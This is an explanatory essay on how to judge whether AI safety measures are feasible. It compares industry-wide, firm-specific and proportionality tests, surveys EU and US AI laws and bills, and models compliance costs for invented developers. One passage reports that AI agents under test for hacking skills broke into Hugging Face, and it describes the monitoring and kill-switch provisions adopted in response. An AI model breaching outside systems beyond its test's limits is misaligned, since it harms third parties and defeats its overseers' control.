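# Judging whether an AI safety measure is feasible: by the industry's means or the developer's own

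## What it means to call a safety measure feasible

A duty to make something safe usually requires only what is feasible, practicable or reasonable, and someone has to decide what that includes. In artificial intelligence, safety measures are precautions that a developer (a firm that trains AI models) could take to reduce the risk from its systems, such as delaying a model's release, testing it beforehand, monitoring its use and guarding it against theft. Roughly, a measure is feasible if those who have to take it have the means to carry it out and pay for it, so the judgment depends largely on whose means are considered.

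Suppose two developers, Alder and Cedar, each release one model a year, and the models are similarly capable. Alder has revenue of 20 billion dollars a year and Cedar has 40 million. For 10 million dollars a model, either firm could have outside specialists spend some weeks trying to turn it to criminal use, such as breaking into computer networks, and then fix the weaknesses they found. Alder could easily afford this. Cedar already spends all its revenue on staff and rented computers, so it would have to give up its next model to pay. Neither firm runs the tests. Alder cannot claim that they were too expensive, but whether Cedar can depends on whether feasibility is judged by the developer's own means or by the industry's. People who agree on all the figures can still disagree about which standard to use.

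Gaps of this kind arise easily in AI. Frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable in existence, need a great deal of compute, the processing capacity, owned or rented, that they use to train and run their models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced systems. But a firm can get close to that bar without a frontier budget, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone may download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list savings in compute, capital and time among the benefits of building on such models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag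 between advanced open-weight models and the best proprietary ones at only several months. Cedar, for example, takes another firm's open-weight model, trains it further and publishes the result.

Alder keeps its model on its own computers, so it can watch for abuse, fix the model or withdraw it. Cedar publishes its model, and once people have downloaded it, Cedar can neither see what they do with it nor take it back. Tse and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of the risk.

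### Technology and money

Legal scholars distinguish technological from economic feasibility. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018), drawing on American rules for workplaces and pollution, describes technological feasibility as how far people could reduce a risk if they tried single-mindedly. Economic feasibility, in Keating's account, concerns the lowest level of risk that the activity can afford to reach. *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (Driesen, 2005) observes that nobody can price a measure until an engineer has described what the firm would install or change.

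Technological feasibility covers methods that exist and methods that one can expect in time. Keating explains that a regulator may therefore ask for more than the best firm now achieves, if it can reasonably predict that the technique will arrive before the deadline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes such forecasts for methods that countries could use to check one another's compliance with an AI agreement. The paper rates a method "high" if the authors know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. The authors have low confidence in most of the ratings, so a regulator who bases a deadline on such a forecast should expect to revise the deadline.

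At this stage, some measures pass for one developer and fail for another. Alder can monitor how people use its model, but Cedar cannot once it has published the weights. That is a poor excuse for Cedar, because it chose to publish them. It is more sensible to judge Cedar by what it could have done the day before.

Judging whether a measure is financially feasible means comparing its cost with what the payer has. Driesen describes how this works for factories. The regulator compares the cost with the company's net earnings and the value of its assets, and leaves out the benefits of cleaner air because the worry is that plants will close. He also explains why closing does not itself count as a feasible measure. Any firm can remove the risk of an activity by giving it up, so if closure counted, everything would be feasible and the word would limit nothing. AI complicates this because delay is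 itself a safety measure. A developer can estimate the cost of holding a model back for three months and compare it with revenue, but holding it back permanently amounts to closure, at least for a developer with only one model.

Some philosophers doubt that feasibility depends on cost at all. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood argues that whether an option is very costly is a separate question from whether it is infeasible. A ruinous option can still deserve consideration if the alternatives would cost even more, but an infeasible one cannot. He also reports unpublished work with Lindauer in which people were no longer reluctant to call a costly option feasible once its costs were stated openly. This suggests that, although safety rules cannot ignore cost, a developer that calls a measure economically infeasible should have to state the cost and the means it exceeds.

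### Unable and unwilling

A developer that says it cannot take a safety measure may only mean that it would rather not. Southwood discusses a definition, which he and Geoffrey Brennan proposed, that separates the two. Under it, something is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. Southwood will almost certainly never do a chicken dance in front of his boss, but it is feasible because he could easily do it if he tried. Eradicating recreational drugs is not feasible for the Australian government, because it would have no reasonable prospect of success however hard it tried. The chance that a firm *will* take a measure is therefore no evidence about whether it *could*. If Alder skips the tests because a rival is about to launch, Alder is unwilling to run them.

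Cedar is unable, or nearly unable, to adopt the measure. *Feasibility* (2016), an Oxford working paper, reports a distinction that the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith draw between hard constraints, which nobody could overcome, and soft ones, which can change. A shortage of money is usually a soft constraint. Cedar's investors might put in more, or Cedar might share the specialists with another small firm. A firm's claim that it can't afford a measure applies to its situation at the time, and is more convincing if the firm can show what it has tried.

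Some cases fall in between. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps is so afraid of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water to save a drowning person. He would succeed if he tried, but he will not try. A company is in a similar position if its shareholders would replace any board that voted for a costly delay. This should not do much to show that the delay is infeasible, because a legal duty exists partly to change what boards and shareholders will accept. Once every company has to delay, shareholders have less reason to punish a board for it.

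Even careful assessments can blur the distinction between technical difficulty and political unwillingness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political will, on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, so its ratings mostly measure technical difficulty. But the lowest rating covers both very difficult technical projects and mechanisms that are "particularly politically intractable", so a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether governments would be unable or unwilling to build the mechanism.

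### Three tests

Under an industry-wide standard, a safety measure is feasible if the industry as a whole could carry it out and pay for it, even if some firms could not. Masur and Posner, who oppose this approach in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, describe it as regulating as far as possible without widespread economic disruption, which regulators gauge by lost revenue or profit, bankruptcies and plant closings. An industry may not be an agent that can try to do anything, a difficulty Southwood raises about groups in general, so the practical question is what would be left of the industry if every firm took the measure. This test works for precautions each firm can take by itself, but if firms would have to act together, their ability to cooperate is a separate question.

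Under a firm-specific standard, a measure is feasible if the particular developer could carry it out and pay for it. The evidence is the developer's accounts and how much it could borrow or raise. A rich developer therefore has greater duties than a poor one for the same model, and a developer's duties increase as it grows.

A proportionality test compares the cost of the measure with the risk it removes, regardless of how rich the firm is. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that cost matters even when the firm could easily pay, because the firm will probably pass it on to the public. The comparison should also include lost usefulness, which the paper illustrates with speed limits. British safety regulation favours safety in this comparison by excusing a firm only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends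 the same principle for frontier AI.

The three tests can give three different answers about the same measure. Suppose a third developer, Birch, has revenue of 2 billion dollars and, like Alder, keeps its model on its own computers. The measure costs each firm 10 million dollars. Suppose also that we can estimate the expected harm it prevents, meaning the harm in dollars multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The estimate is 4 million dollars for Alder, because monitoring would catch most of the abuse anyway, and 2 million for Birch, which has fewer customers. It is 30 million for Cedar, which has no second chance to prevent harm after release.

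| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost of the tests | Expected harm removed | Must test: industry-wide | Must test: firm-specific | Must test: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 billion | $10 million | $4 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Birch | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million | Yes | No | Yes |

Together the three firms would spend 30 million dollars, about 0.14 per cent of their combined revenue of just over 22 billion, and the industry would survive the loss of Cedar. The industry-wide standard therefore requires all three to adopt the measure, while the firm-specific standard exempts Cedar. The proportionality test, without the British tilt, requires the measure only of Cedar, the one firm that cannot pay for it.

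Estimates of what a safety measure costs are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it would prevent. Developers can get quotes for testing, but nobody has a comparable source for the probability that a criminal will use a particular model to do a particular kind of damage. Comparing cost with benefit also fails when the possible harm is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if a release carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and a plain comparison would justify any precaution, whatever its cost.

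Scholars have argued for years over whether affordability is the right test. Masur and Posner conclude that feasibility analysis produces both too much regulation and too little. Both could happen with the invented figures. Alder and Birch would spend 20 million dollars to prevent 6 million dollars of harm, while an industry made up only of firms like Cedar would escape a measure worth three times its cost. Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, replied that rules should be strict unless they bring widespread shutdowns, because consumption beyond what people need to live on has little connection with their welfare. Keating objects to weighing total savings against total harm, because the people who save money are not the people who get hurt. In his view, small savings to many people do not make up for a devastating injury to someone else, however large the total. Better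 estimates would narrow the dispute with Masur and Posner over particular rules, but they would not answer Keating's objection.

### Who decides, and when

A regulator writes a rule before any harm has happened, for firms it has never examined and some that do not yet exist. It cannot inspect every firm's finances, and a rule that depended on them would be hard to write and easy to game, so it judges feasibility by the industry's means. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the American policy group ARI, has the regulator draw on industry practice when it sets standards, and limits the duties to a handful of well-resourced frontier developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly suggests regulating developers once their yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. Setting the boundary by wealth avoids most arguments about who can pay, but it would exempt Cedar,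 whose release is where the tests do the most good.

Schuett and colleagues contrast high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with specific rules. A regulator that writes a specific rule decides in advance which measure everyone must take, whereas one that writes a principle leaves whoever applies it to judge what is feasible.

An inspector or auditor judges whether a measure is feasible for one firm, usually while it is still operating, and can look at both its systems and its accounts. The inspector has less freedom than the rule-writer, who may already have chosen the test.

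A court often considers feasibility after an accident, when it has one defendant and evidence of what that defendant did. It naturally focuses on that firm's conduct, but it can ask what a competent developer would have done in the same position without considering the firm's finances. It also has to set aside its knowledge of the accident when it asks what was feasible on the day of release. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) surveys scholars, including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who favour rules in advance over lawsuits for AI, partly because such rules may prevent harm, while a lawsuit can only compensate for it. Even compensation is doubtful with a firm like Cedar, since victims cannot collect more than Cedar and its insurers have.

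Developers are the first to judge whether a measure is feasible. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or adopted frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions the companies intend to introduce as their models become more capable. A developer knows its own costs better than any outsider, but it also has the strongest interest in finding a measure infeasible. If it keeps a dated record of the figures it relied on, an auditor or a court can check them later.

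A decision-maker does best to start with the wording of the rule, because it may already specify the test, and AI statutes differ on this. The next step is to estimate what the measure would cost developers of different sizes. After that comes the choice of comparison group, the firms whose means and practices set the standard. In an industry where a few firms hold most of the compute, this choice can determine the result. The decision-maker can then test the measure against the industry's means and weigh its cost against the risk. A firm's claim that it cannot pay should be considered after that, when there are figures to check it against. Measures that no developer can take alone come last, because a firm with ample money may still be unable to carry them out without its rivals.

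## What AI laws and proposed duties of care ask of developers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits one of its central safety duties to what is "technically feasible". American state laws mostly require large developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it, which leaves each developer to decide how much safety to promise. Congress has passed no AI safety law, although its members were circulating several bills by December 2026. Few of these texts mention what a measure costs, so a reader often has to infer the test for feasibility from a word such as "reasonable" or "acceptable". It helps to separate the words that define who is covered from those that define how much a covered developer must do.

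### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for finished products apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education. Article 9 requires providers, the Act's term for developers that put a system on the market, to identify risks and to eliminate or reduce them "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The European Commission's 2021 proposal used the phrase "as far as possible", which left some room to argue that a ruinous measure was not possible. The adopted phrase covers only what engineers can do. Taken alone, it would be harsher than any of the three tests, because a measure could bankrupt the whole industry and still be technically feasible.

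Other words in Article 9 soften this. The duty covers only risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users technical information, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". A provider that wants cost to count will rely on those two words. It could cite *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, which argues that cost matters even when the firm could easily pay. That argument leads to a proportionality test, which gives no special help to a poor provider because a risk to job applicants is no more acceptable when a small firm causes it.

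Article 8 adds that providers must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider therefore can't defend an outdated method by saying that its staff know no other. It also doesn't have to use a technique that only one laboratory has mastered, because such a technique isn't generally acknowledged.

Article 17 covers quality management, meaning a provider's written procedures, records and lines of responsibility. How a provider implements these must be "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation", but every provider must meet the same standard of rigour and level of protection. If Alder and Cedar each sold a system for screening job applicants, Cedar could have a shorter manual, but its system would have to meet the same safety requirements as Alder's.

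The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The heaviest apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, with no exception for cost. Article 56, on the codes of practice that fill in the detail, requires measures "proportionate to the risks", which again suggests a proportionality test. It allows for signatories' size only in how they report and in the indicators used to track their progress.

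Recital 109 comes closest to a firm-specific standard. It calls for compliance to be proportionate to the type of provider and take due account of its size, and for small firms to have simplified ways of complying that do not represent "an excessive cost". A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. This one also concerns *ways* of complying, so it probably lets small firms fill in shorter forms rather than leave out a test.

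The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers can sign voluntarily to help show that they meet these duties, fits that reading. Its Safety and Security chapter allows simplified compliance, such as exemption from some reporting commitments, for small and medium-sized enterprises (in EU usage, firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750 staff). Small signatories may also ask the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, for help with evaluations. None of these provisions raises the level of risk that a small firm may accept.

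The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model. A signatory can do without them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Cedar can find specialists but cannot pay them, so neither exception fits its case well.

Cedar might escape the duties altogether because it starts from another firm's model. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a developer that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cedar's means affect the outcome only indirectly, by limiting how much compute it can rent.

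### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts its main duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk, including their thresholds, mitigations and use of outside assessors.

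SB 53 does not set a required level of mitigation, so it has little need to limit mitigation to what is feasible or affordable, and it does not do so. Its closest provision requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Those practices reflect what the industry already does, which may be much less than it could do. The word "reasonable" appears in an exception for false statements that a developer made in good faith, where it concerns the developer's honesty rather than its precautions.

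California therefore holds a large developer mostly to its own promise, and the penalty for breaking it is modest. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million. If Alder promised the 10-million-dollar outside tests but skipped them, and a court counted that as a single violation, the fine would be at most a tenth of what Alder saved.

New York moved in the same direction. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Applying that standard would have meant deciding how much risk is reasonable and whether the cost of reducing it counts. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the ban with publication and reporting duties close to California's, and with a similar revenue threshold. Jonathan Tam, of the law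 firm Baker McKenzie, says the act takes effect in January 2027. He also says the Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These audits make it harder for a developer to break its promises, but if its plan is weak, an auditor checking compliance can report only whether the developer followed it.

California legislators had earlier tried to impose a general standard of care with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over 100 million dollars to train. It would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and to consider industry best practices in doing so. "Reasonable care" is a term from negligence law, where courts commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk. Newsom objected that the bill covered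 only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later kept a size threshold but dropped the standard of care.

In November 2026 his office proposed going further, recommending that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If legislators took "all" literally, the standards would apply to Cedar, and legislators would have to decide whether a firm's means matter, a question that mostly doesn't arise under SB 53.

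### What a size threshold decides

Two developers with models above the compute threshold could fall on opposite sides of California's revenue threshold, one with revenue of 510 million dollars last year and the other with 490 million. The outside tests would cost each of them 10 million, about 2 per cent of revenue. Their means would be practically the same, but only the first would have to publish a framework and follow it. The second would still have to publish a shorter report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents.

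The first developer is above the line, but that alone does not oblige it to buy the tests. It has to provide only what its framework promises, whether that is several weeks of work by outside specialists or occasional outside advice. Alder, with nearly forty times the revenue, has the same duty. A threshold thus resembles a firm-specific standard only in using a developer's finances to decide whether the law applies, since they have no further effect on how much the developer must do.

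Legislators can make the step less abrupt by adding tiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte whose text of July 22 would create federal oversight of frontier models, has three:

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; notice of safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
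| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | A published framework; a yearly independent audit of compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | A licensed outside body that judges whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

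If revenues hold steady, Cedar takes in 120 million dollars over three years and passes the first revenue threshold. But it spends only what it earns, so its spending falls far short of 1 billion dollars. Birch takes in 6 billion dollars and would be a large developer if it spent between 1 and 10 billion on AI. Alder takes in 60 billion and would be a very large developer if it spent at least 10 billion.

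Cedar may not be a frontier developer. The bill counts the compute for "the original training run" plus any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. It is unclear whether that includes an original run by someone else. If it does, all the compute counted for the model Cedar downloaded also counts toward Cedar's total, and Cedar has to publish a report and give notice of incidents. The result is nearly the opposite under European law for a developer that adds only a little compute.

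Small differences in drafting can change who is covered. The House bill requires both revenue and spending, so a start-up with 5 billion dollars of investors' money and no product would not count as large, however much it spent on training. The developer Anthropic proposed requiring only one of the two in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded 500 million dollars or its yearly AI research budget exceeded 1 billion. The start-up would be covered once its research spending passed 1 billion dollars a year.

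The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their AI systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system would be covered only if it both cost over $100 million in compute to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model would therefore be exempt until it reached the revenue threshold, which is odd for a power meant for emergencies.

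Thresholds also go out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge would set each one to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account more efficient training and changes in cost. But the Act would only let the official "increase" the thresholds. If training became cheap enough for a firm of Cedar's size to build a catastrophically risky model from scratch, the official could not lower the spending threshold to cover that firm, and Congress would have to amend the law.

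A legislature can also regulate without a threshold, as California did in AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. A June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden AB 2013 and limited such reporting to frontier developers. An explanatory note from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed start-ups and "lower resourced organizations" among those the draft would exempt. That phrase refers to a firm's means, but only to describe who would be exempt, and it does not ease the duties of firms that are still covered.

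### Standards in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act sets a level of safety for the largest developers it covers. A licensed outside body must judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, regardless of the developer's finances.

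This definition looks like a proportionality test, but it compares the benefits of the whole model with all the risk that remains, rather than judging one measure at a time. Suppose Alder's model had expected benefits of 5 billion dollars and an expected catastrophic loss of 1 billion. Its mitigation would already be acceptable, so Alder could refuse a further measure that cost 1 million dollars and removed 100 million of the expected loss. A proportionality test would require that measure. The definition can also be stricter than a proportionality test. A model with benefits of 50 million dollars and a remaining risk of 60 million would fail the definition even after its developer had taken every precaution worth its cost.

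This standard would rarely apply to the outside tests in the running example. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, and most crimes do less harm than that.

Feasibility has even less influence on the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of the developer. The order would have to describe any corrective action that would help, but the Secretary could issue it even if there were none, so a developer could not defeat it by proving that no fix exists. The bill therefore allows for the possibility that the only remedy may be to stop, which feasibility tests usually avoid.

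Congresswoman Trahan, a Democrat who co-led the original bill, has since revised it, and two newer proposals compete with hers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three as they stood on December 4:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
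- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet standards that the government sets. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Under a binding standard, the officials who write it decide what is feasible. If they required 10 million dollars of testing before every release, a developer that thought this excessive could no longer argue over what "reasonable" means and would have to challenge the standard or seek an exemption. A limit on the growth of capabilities raises the question of burden most sharply, because it delays the developer, and how much the delay hurts it depends largely on what rivals do in the meantime.

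The Kill Switch Act imposes a more absolute duty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes it as requiring covered companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems. For a company that publishes its model's weights, as Cedar does, the duty is feasible only until release, so a court would have to decide whether publishing the weights was itself the breach.

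Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill based on its June framework. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays details that Politico published on October 16. Developers would have to test their models, be open about the findings and have independent evaluators review them. The government could block a model only with a federal judge's agreement, and only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These conditions limit when the government can act, but they don't establish how careful a developer must be. A company spokesperson told AFP, in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, that developers would also have to maintain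 a "robust" security programme, a term as open to interpretation as "reasonable".

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. He has a point about feasibility, since the July text of the FRONTIER Act at least lets an outside body find a very large developer's precautions inadequate before harm is imminent.

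### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators came closest to reviving the approach of SB 1047. On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" under which companies would design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Reuters reported that the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers for evidence that they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

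The missing definition matters more here than it would in a law with a revenue threshold, because the proposal was to cover the most capable models. Cedar's model is about as capable as Alder's, so Cedar might well be covered. If the duty covers the kind of harm that outside testing prevents, the meaning of "reasonable" would decide which developers have to pay for that testing. All three would have to pay under the industry-wide standard, all but Cedar under the firm-specific one, and only Cedar under proportionality. The senators could have settled this with a short clause, such as "having regard to the developer's resources" or "regardless of the developer's size".

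Without such a clause, the commerce secretary would have had to choose a reading when asking for evidence, and a court might later have chosen a different one. The burden of proof would also have fallen on companies, which were to *demonstrate* that they took reasonable precautions, so a developer with no record of what a measure would have cost would have been in a weak position under any of the three readings.

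Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight.

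Any federal law would also need a rule on how it affects state laws. The Senate proposal and Anthropic's draft would both override some of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Under a federal floor, a developer may have to satisfy several tests at once, not just the most lenient one.

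### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | Words on cost, feasibility or size | Test implied | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of any size | "technically feasible"; "reasonably"; "acceptable" | Technological feasibility, softened by proportionality | Whether cost can make a risk "acceptable" |
| EU AI Act and Code, models with systemic risk | Providers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | "state of the art"; "proportionate to the risks"; "an excessive cost" | Proportionality for measures; firm-specific for reporting | How far simplified compliance may go |
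| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | "industry-consensus best practices" | None; the developer sets its own level | How much mitigation is enough |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, on lines close to California's | Revenue threshold | None; close to SB 53 | How much mitigation is enough |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers subject to its audit duty | Yearly independent compliance audit | None from the audit duty itself | What an auditor should do about a weak plan |
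| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | "reasonable care" | Proportionality, by way of negligence law | What care is reasonable for a new technology |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Three tiers by compute, revenue and spending | "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | A model's benefits against its remaining risk | How to estimate either side |
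| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Standards that the government sets | Whichever test officials use in writing them | The standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute and $500 million in revenue from the system | "technical capability" to shut down | None; the duty is to keep the capability | How it applies to published weights |
| Senate duty of care (stalled) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | "reasonable" | Any of the three | What counts as reasonable |
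| Anthropic's draft bill | In the framework behind it, over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research a year | "robust" security; imminent risk before the government can block a model | None for precautions | How much testing and security is enough |

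## Working out what a measure costs developers of different sizes

Experts mostly think that developers could carry out the common safety measures with existing methods. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, including outside audits before release, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and protection for whistleblowers. Respondents judged how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, and could mark a measure as not technically feasible. At least 91 per cent considered each measure feasible, rising to 98 per cent for outside audits and for filters.

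The 2024 survey did not establish what each firm could afford. Uuk and colleagues asked about providers of *large* general-purpose models, so we can learn little from the answers about a firm like Cedar. The ratings were also based on the assumption that the law would require the measures and that developers would carry them out well. Only 7.9 per cent of the respondents, about six people, came from industry, where they might have seen what the measures cost. Uuk and colleagues leave resource constraints to future research. A regulator who accepts that a measure is technically possible therefore still has to work out what it costs for firms that may differ several hundredfold in size.

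### Fixed and variable costs

The cost of a measure is the difference between a developer's finances with it and without it. The developer spends money on staff, tools and compute, and may lose revenue if it releases a model late or its filters block harmless requests. Any money the measure saves reduces the cost.

Some of this is a fixed cost, which is the same whatever the size of the firm. The rest is a variable cost, which grows with the firm's compute or use. If *F* is the yearly fixed cost, *K* is what the developer spends on compute in a year, and *v* is the extra compute as a share of *K*, then:

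cost = *F* + *v* × *K*

Dividing by yearly revenue, *R*, gives the burden on the firm:

burden = *F*/*R* + *v* × *K*/*R*

*F*/*R* grows without limit as a firm's revenue shrinks. The second term stays about the same across firms that spend a similar share of their revenue on compute.

The outside tests that Alder, Birch and Cedar considered had only a fixed cost. To show what happens when a measure also uses compute, we use three more invented developers with compute budgets, called Large, Middle and Small. All three run their models on computers they control. Under the measure, each developer monitors how people use its models, has outsiders test every new model, and pays for a yearly audit. This costs each developer 60 million dollars a year plus 3 per cent of its compute spending. For simplicity, we assume the measure causes no delay, lost sales or savings.

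| Developer (invented) | Yearly revenue | Yearly compute spending | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $50 billion | $30 billion | $60 million | $900 million | $960 million | 1.9% |
| Middle | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $60 million | $45 million | $105 million | 5.3% |
| Small | $100 million | $80 million | $60 million | $2.4 million | $62.4 million | 62.4% |

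The measure costs Large about fifteen times as much as Small, but Large has 500 times the revenue. The fixed cost makes the burden unequal, taking 0.12 per cent of Large's revenue, 3 per cent of Middle's and 60 per cent of Small's. The compute cost takes 1.8, 2.25 and 2.4 per cent, so without the fixed cost all three would carry nearly the same burden. Small has 20 million dollars left after paying for compute, and the measure would cost three times that.

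### Staff, tests and audits

Staff are often a fixed cost because a small firm needs some of the same people as a large one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI set up afterwards. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

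A developer with a hundred customers would need someone to answer an alert at three in the morning, just as OpenAI does. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees on 40-hour weeks. Having people on call at home is cheaper, but a very small firm may not have enough qualified people to share the nights. A larger developer gets more alerts and eventually has to hire more people to handle them, so beyond a certain size part of the staffing cost rises with the number of alerts.

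Outside assessments also take a lot of labour. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is putting a team of six inside the company for four months, which is two person-years of work. At an invented rate of 500,000 dollars per person per year, the labour would cost 1 million dollars, or 0.002 per cent of Large's revenue and 1 per cent of Small's.

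An assessment costs more than the assessors' wages. OpenAI is also supplying compute and tools for Apollo's tests, and access to researchers who can explain the systems. Those researchers could be doing other work, so the estimate should include their time even though no one bills for it. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. How long this takes depends on the model and how the developer trained it, so having fewer customers would save Small little on such an assessment.

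California's report on a new model also probably needs about as many pages whether the model has few users or many. A developer that releases ten models a year has more to write than one that releases a single model, so an estimate should count models as well as firms. The Illinois compliance audit may cost more at a company with more staff and systems to examine, but not 500 times more.

### Compute

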